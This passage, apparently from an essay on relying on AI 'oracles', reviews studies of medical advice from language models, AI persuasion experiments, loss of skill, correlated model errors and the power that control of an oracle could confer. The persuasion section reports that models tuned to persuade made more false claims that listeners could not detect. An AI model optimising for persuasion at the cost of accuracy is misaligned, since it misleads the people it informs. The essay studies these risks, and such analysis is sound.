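Participants ignored good medical advice in Bean and colleagues' study but accepted bad advice in Shaw and Nave's, and the form of the advice may explain much of the difference. Shaw and Nave's assistant received the full question and gave one definite answer, while the medical models gave several possibilities based on whatever the user had thought to mention. People seem to find it easy to adopt a single answer and hard to choose from a list, whether or not the advice is correct. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

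The medical trial gives a strong reason not to expect an oracle's users to be as accurate as its test score. Bean and colleagues found that scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how people did in the trial, and that results with simulated patients predicted people's performance only weakly. Doctors can have the same trouble. In an earlier study that Bean and colleagues cite, doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups. The models in the medical trial date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more fully.

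### Persuasion and accuracy

An oracle's developer could try to get people to follow its advice by making its answers more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) suggests that this would have a drawback. In the study, 76,977 people in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

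Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point. Training also made models more persuasive. In one method, a reward model rated at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one rated most persuasive.

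Methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. A developer who rewarded persuasion could therefore get a less truthful oracle without directly rewarding false claims.

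*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In text conversations they moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the study had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

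The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners rated the slower AI as 7.5 points more human-like but found it less persuasive, so in this experiment at least, seeming human was not what made the AI convincing.

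In a further experiment, people talked to the AI or to a professional fundraiser and could then donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants had also agreed to long text conversations with strangers, which voters and donors seldom do. A human persuader might do better in person than by typing.

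The models in these experiments were told to persuade, unlike an oracle that someone consults for information. The most important result for oracles is that listeners' sense that a speaker had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were false. Goldman's novice could try to judge experts by their arguments, but these listeners mostly couldn't tell which arguments rested on false claims. That is a good reason to rely on an oracle's past record where there is one, and to be wary of long, impressive answers where there isn't.

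### Loss of skill

If people defer for years, they may lose the ability to notice mistakes. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised experiment, so a heavier workload or a change in patients could explain some of the fall.

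*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they retained. It argues that calculators left the reasoning to the student, while a chatbot can take it over. This explanation is plausible, but it is still an interpretation. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) makes a similar argument about programmers who stop understanding their own software, but it doesn't measure that loss of understanding.

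Using AI can be worthwhile even if it erodes a skill. Suppose doctors found growths in six more patients out of a hundred when the AI was on, but six fewer when it was off because using it had weakened their skills. Patients would gain overall as long as it was on more than half the time. But this calculation leaves out doctors' need for unaided skill to catch the AI's mistakes. Lange's rule assumes users stay alert enough to spot its exceptions. He hopes following the rule would keep them in practice, but Shaw and Nave's participants seldom scrutinised answers even to short puzzles.

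### Shared mistakes

When many people consult the same oracle, they make the same mistakes. Suppose each doctor in a country is wrong about 20% of difficult cases, independently of the others, and an oracle is wrong about 5%. A patient who can consult only one of them should choose the oracle. But two doctors would both be wrong in only 4% of these cases, so when one made a mistake, the patient would usually notice that the other disagreed. If both doctors repeat the oracle's answer, they never disagree, and they are wrong in 5% of these cases.

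Consulting several oracles helps only if their mistakes differ. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The study didn't measure the harm to a society that relies on these models, and the evidence about that harm is mostly theoretical. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can end up with worse recruits overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues for organisational and legal rules to protect collective reasoning.

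### Power over the oracle

Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an oracle could be dangerous even if it worked as intended. A sufficiently capable one would give whoever controlled it immense power, perhaps enough to overcome all rivals, and they might not use it for the common good. The argument concerns a system far more capable than any that researchers have tested. It doesn't depend on persuasion, because an operator who could ask for the best military strategy and keep the answer secret would have an advantage without convincing anyone else.

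Persuasion is another, more immediate way to gain power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this power could go to the users with the best access, such as rich companies and governments. Even if everyone had equal access, it could also go to suppliers, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. The experiments measured how persuasive the models were but not who would gain from it, and cheap persuasion might help small charities more than large ones.

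The 2025 experiments give some support to the more hopeful possibility. Hackenburg and colleagues used their reply-picking method to raise a small, freely available model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger GPT-4o model. If anyone with a laptop can run a persuasive model, no single company controls persuasion, though fraudsters could use such a model as easily as charities could.

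An oracle that people trust for its accuracy would be harder to copy, because a rival would need an equally good record as well as an equally good model. Its owner would also have less need to lie, because the owner, like the newspaper editor with three honest forecasts about a bank, could choose which answer to publish without damaging the oracle's record.
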